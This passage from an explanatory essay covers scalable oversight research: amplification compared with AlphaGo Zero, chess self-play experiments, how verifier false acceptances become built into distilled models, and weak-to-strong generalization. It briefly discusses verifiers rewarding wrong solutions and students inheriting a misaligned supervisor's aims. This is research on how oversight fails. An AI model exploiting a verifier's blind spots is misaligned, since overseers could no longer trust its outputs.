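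So the loop can work without known outcomes if the questions always split correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split real questions this well. Errors could also build up. If an answer depends on five subanswers and the model gets each right 95% of the time, all five are right 77% of the time. If the next level needs five of those answers, the figure falls to 28%. A person might slow the decline by noticing that some subanswers conflict, but there would be no final result to check for errors that nobody noticed.

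Christiano compared his proposal with AlphaGo Zero in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a post from October 2017. In both, a fast model learns to imitate a slower process that gives better answers. The process uses the model, so it improves as the model does. He hoped this could avoid the need for a reward function, which might reward the wrong thing. Each improvement would have to preserve the model's good intentions as well as make it more capable. He thought that letting a well-intentioned model think for longer might preserve those intentions, but that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not.

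In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, and that amplification has no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for the toy experiments. Another difference, according to AlexMennen's (2018) *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, is that people measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating its ability from its aims. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore little evidence that good intentions would survive many rounds of amplification.

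AlphaGo Zero's search relies on the network's evaluations, and the winner becomes known only when the self-play game ends. The forum contributor fig points this out to correct Christiano's post, which says that the search plays games out to see who wins. The search is therefore more like amplification than the post suggests, since both rely mainly on the model's own judgement. The main difference is that AlphaGo Zero also trains on the results.

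### Self-improvement on two computers

Known outcomes don't guarantee that the loop will work. Alsakka, whose frozen chess network kept gaining from more search, also tried to improve such networks without Stockfish's help. At first, self-play failed because a weak network couldn't force checkmate, so most games were drawn and the value output had little to learn from. When Alsakka started from a network already trained on Stockfish's evaluations, training on small batches of new games made it forget what it had learned, and its rating fell from 2150 to 1407. After Alsakka fixed both problems, self-play levelled off at about 1950 to 2030, below the 2150 that training on Stockfish's evaluations had produced.

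Alsakka then tried evolution. Each generation consisted of 16 randomly altered copies of the network, and the best replaced the champion if it also passed a confirmation match. The champion eventually seemed to be 47 Elo stronger than the original, but in a 400-game rematch it was 24 to 41 Elo weaker. A 47 Elo advantage corresponds to a score of 56.7%. If there were no draws, a player would score at least that high against an equal opponent in about 8% of 120-game matches, the length Alsakka used for confirmation. Over many generations, a copy can therefore easily pass by luck.

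Letting several networks vote on the move didn't help either. The table gives the average loss per move in hundredths of a pawn, as judged by Stockfish.

| Networks voting | Vote | Best single network | Best network chosen for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54.7 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 54.8 | 52.2 | 20.8 |
| 9 | 56.0 | 53.1 | 19.9 |

The vote never beat the best member, although most of the differences are within measurement error. The last column shows that the members' votes often included a much better move than the one the group chose. Sampling from language models has the same problem when coverage is high but a vote can't pick the correct answer.

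Agreement was still a useful sign of confidence. In a test on 400 positions, networks of different designs matched Stockfish's move 94% of the time when they were unanimous and 37% when they all disagreed. For networks of the same design, the figures were 65% and 22%. An overseer could use disagreement to decide which answers to check more closely. But part of the effect probably comes from easy positions, where good networks agree because the right move is obvious. The networks also seem to have learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which would make them more likely to agree with Stockfish even where it is wrong.

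Alsakka warns that these failures apply to small-scale training, not to self-play in general. The experiments ran on two desktop computers, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate games. Alsakka estimates that AlphaZero played about a thousand times as many games, and found that strength rose with the number of games. The self-play trials also used the game's rules to score every result, so they don't test whether the loop works without known outcomes.

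### How false acceptances return

Developers of language models often run a similar loop with a verifier in place of the rules. The model writes answers, the verifier accepts some of them, and the model trains on those. In the earlier example, 20% of all answers were correct, but a verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers raised that share to 69% among the answers it accepted. A model that learned to imitate the accepted answers perfectly would reach 69% on its first attempt.

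But distillation would also build the verifier's errors into the model, so all the model's remaining mistakes would be ones that the verifier accepts. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, its false acceptance rate on the model's wrong answers would rise from 10% to 100%, even though the verifier itself had not changed. Sampling more answers or repeating the loop would then leave the success rate at 69%.

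Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show that the problem can get worse when the aim is to keep finding new correct answers. Let M be the share of samples that are both correct and new, and U the share that are wrong. With true and false acceptance rates τ and f, the ratio of wrong answers to new correct ones among those accepted is roughly

fU / (τM).

M falls as the model uses up the easy discoveries. The table is based on the assumptions that half of all samples are wrong, that τ is 90% and, in the middle column, that f is 1%.

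| New correct answers among samples | Wrong share of new acceptances | False acceptance rate needed to keep the wrong share at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 4% |
| 1% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 0.02% |

A verifier that was accurate enough at the start can therefore fill the training data with mistakes later. The formula counts a wrong answer every time the verifier accepts it but counts a correct answer only once, so it overstates the number of different mistakes if the model repeats the same few.

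Training can also make a mistake more common. In Avestimehr and colleagues' simplified model, each round of training can multiply the odds of an accepted answer relative to one that the model hasn't yet found. If the factor is 1.5, ten rounds make those odds 58 times as high. A wrong answer that the verifier has accepted gets the same boost, so it keeps appearing in later samples. Pulling the model towards its original version limits the boost but leaves the wrong answer in the training data. If that pull is a fifth as strong as the pull towards the latest version, the total boost in this example never exceeds a factor of about 7.6.

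*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automatic verifier accepted wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked solutions the verifier had accepted. Rao and colleagues grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier had accepted some solutions and rejected others. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Rao and colleagues attribute many such errors to lucky guesses, where faulty reasoning leads to the right final answer. Two AI judges reported far fewer errors, at most 24% for the hardest group.

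They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for four rounds on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With 16 attempts per problem, its average accuracy fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. With two attempts, its accuracy after the fourth round was 21.7%. But two Qwen models did slightly better with 16 attempts than with two, so extra sampling didn't always hurt.

In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct answers in the training data with zero, so that the verifier would reward some wrong solutions. The model found solutions matching the false answers at a rate of 28% with 16 attempts, compared with 4% with two. Yet the model that used 16 attempts finished with 19.1% accuracy, compared with 12.7% for the one that used two. This is likely because the extra attempts also supplied many more correct solutions to learn from.

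In Rao and colleagues' own method, the model makes only two attempts. If both fail, it is given a failed solution and the correct answer and asked to write a corrected solution. Accuracy rose from 19.8% to 22.2% over the four rounds, and reached 20.4% in the test with false answers. But the method requires an answer key, which someone overseeing a stronger system may not have.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

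A model doesn't have to copy every mistake in its training data. Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false and gets a random 20% of them wrong. For each kind of statement, the correct label is still the most common one, so a capable student that looks for a general rule can become more accurate than its supervisor. But if the supervisor always makes the same mistake on the same kind of statement, the student can learn that mistake as part of the rule.

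Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with language models. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They measured success as

(student − supervisor) / (strong model with correct labels − supervisor),

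so a student that scored 70% would have recovered half the gap between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 80%.

The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when training also encouraged confidence in its own predictions. Burns and colleagues suggest that the strong model already has much of the ability it needs, so the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which task to do.

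Burns and colleagues found much weaker results when the student was learning to be a reward model. This result matters most for improving an overseer, because a reward model is itself a verifier. They also warn that their setup may be too easy. The strong models had seen plenty of human-level work in their original training, whereas a superhuman model might have seen little superhuman work. Such a model might also imitate human errors more easily than these models imitated a small model's errors.

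Later work has found ways to improve the labels. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak supervisors and reports significant gains for the student on both familiar and new kinds of data. In *SwS* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving through reinforcement learning on answers from a teacher that was generally worse at mathematics. *SwS* filtered out problems on which the student and teacher consistently disagreed. This removes many of the teacher's errors, but not those the student shares. It also discards problems that the teacher gets right and the student always fails, although the student has the most to learn from these.

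Weak supervision still has limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a persistent gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and notes that confidently wrong labels can completely destabilise learning when the new data differ from the old. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that training for too long can make the student overfit to the supervisor's labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) notes that a student may also learn a misaligned supervisor's aims.

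The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves that a simple kind of student learns only some of its supervisors' errors, so weighting supervisors by their own errors can be far from optimal. An overseer whose frequent mistakes look random to the student could be more useful than one whose rarer mistakes are easy to copy.

Researchers have begun to train verifiers as well as generators. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most useful examples from data with noisy labels to train a model that checks steps of biological reasoning. In the debate training described earlier, a solver and a critic learned together, but the judge stayed fixed. DeepSeek's system for mathematical proofs comes closer to AlphaZero's loop, because its verifier learns from the results of more thorough checks. But a proof written in ordinary language can't be scored by fixed rules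 the way a finished game of chess can, so if the thorough checks share a mistake, the verifier learns it too.
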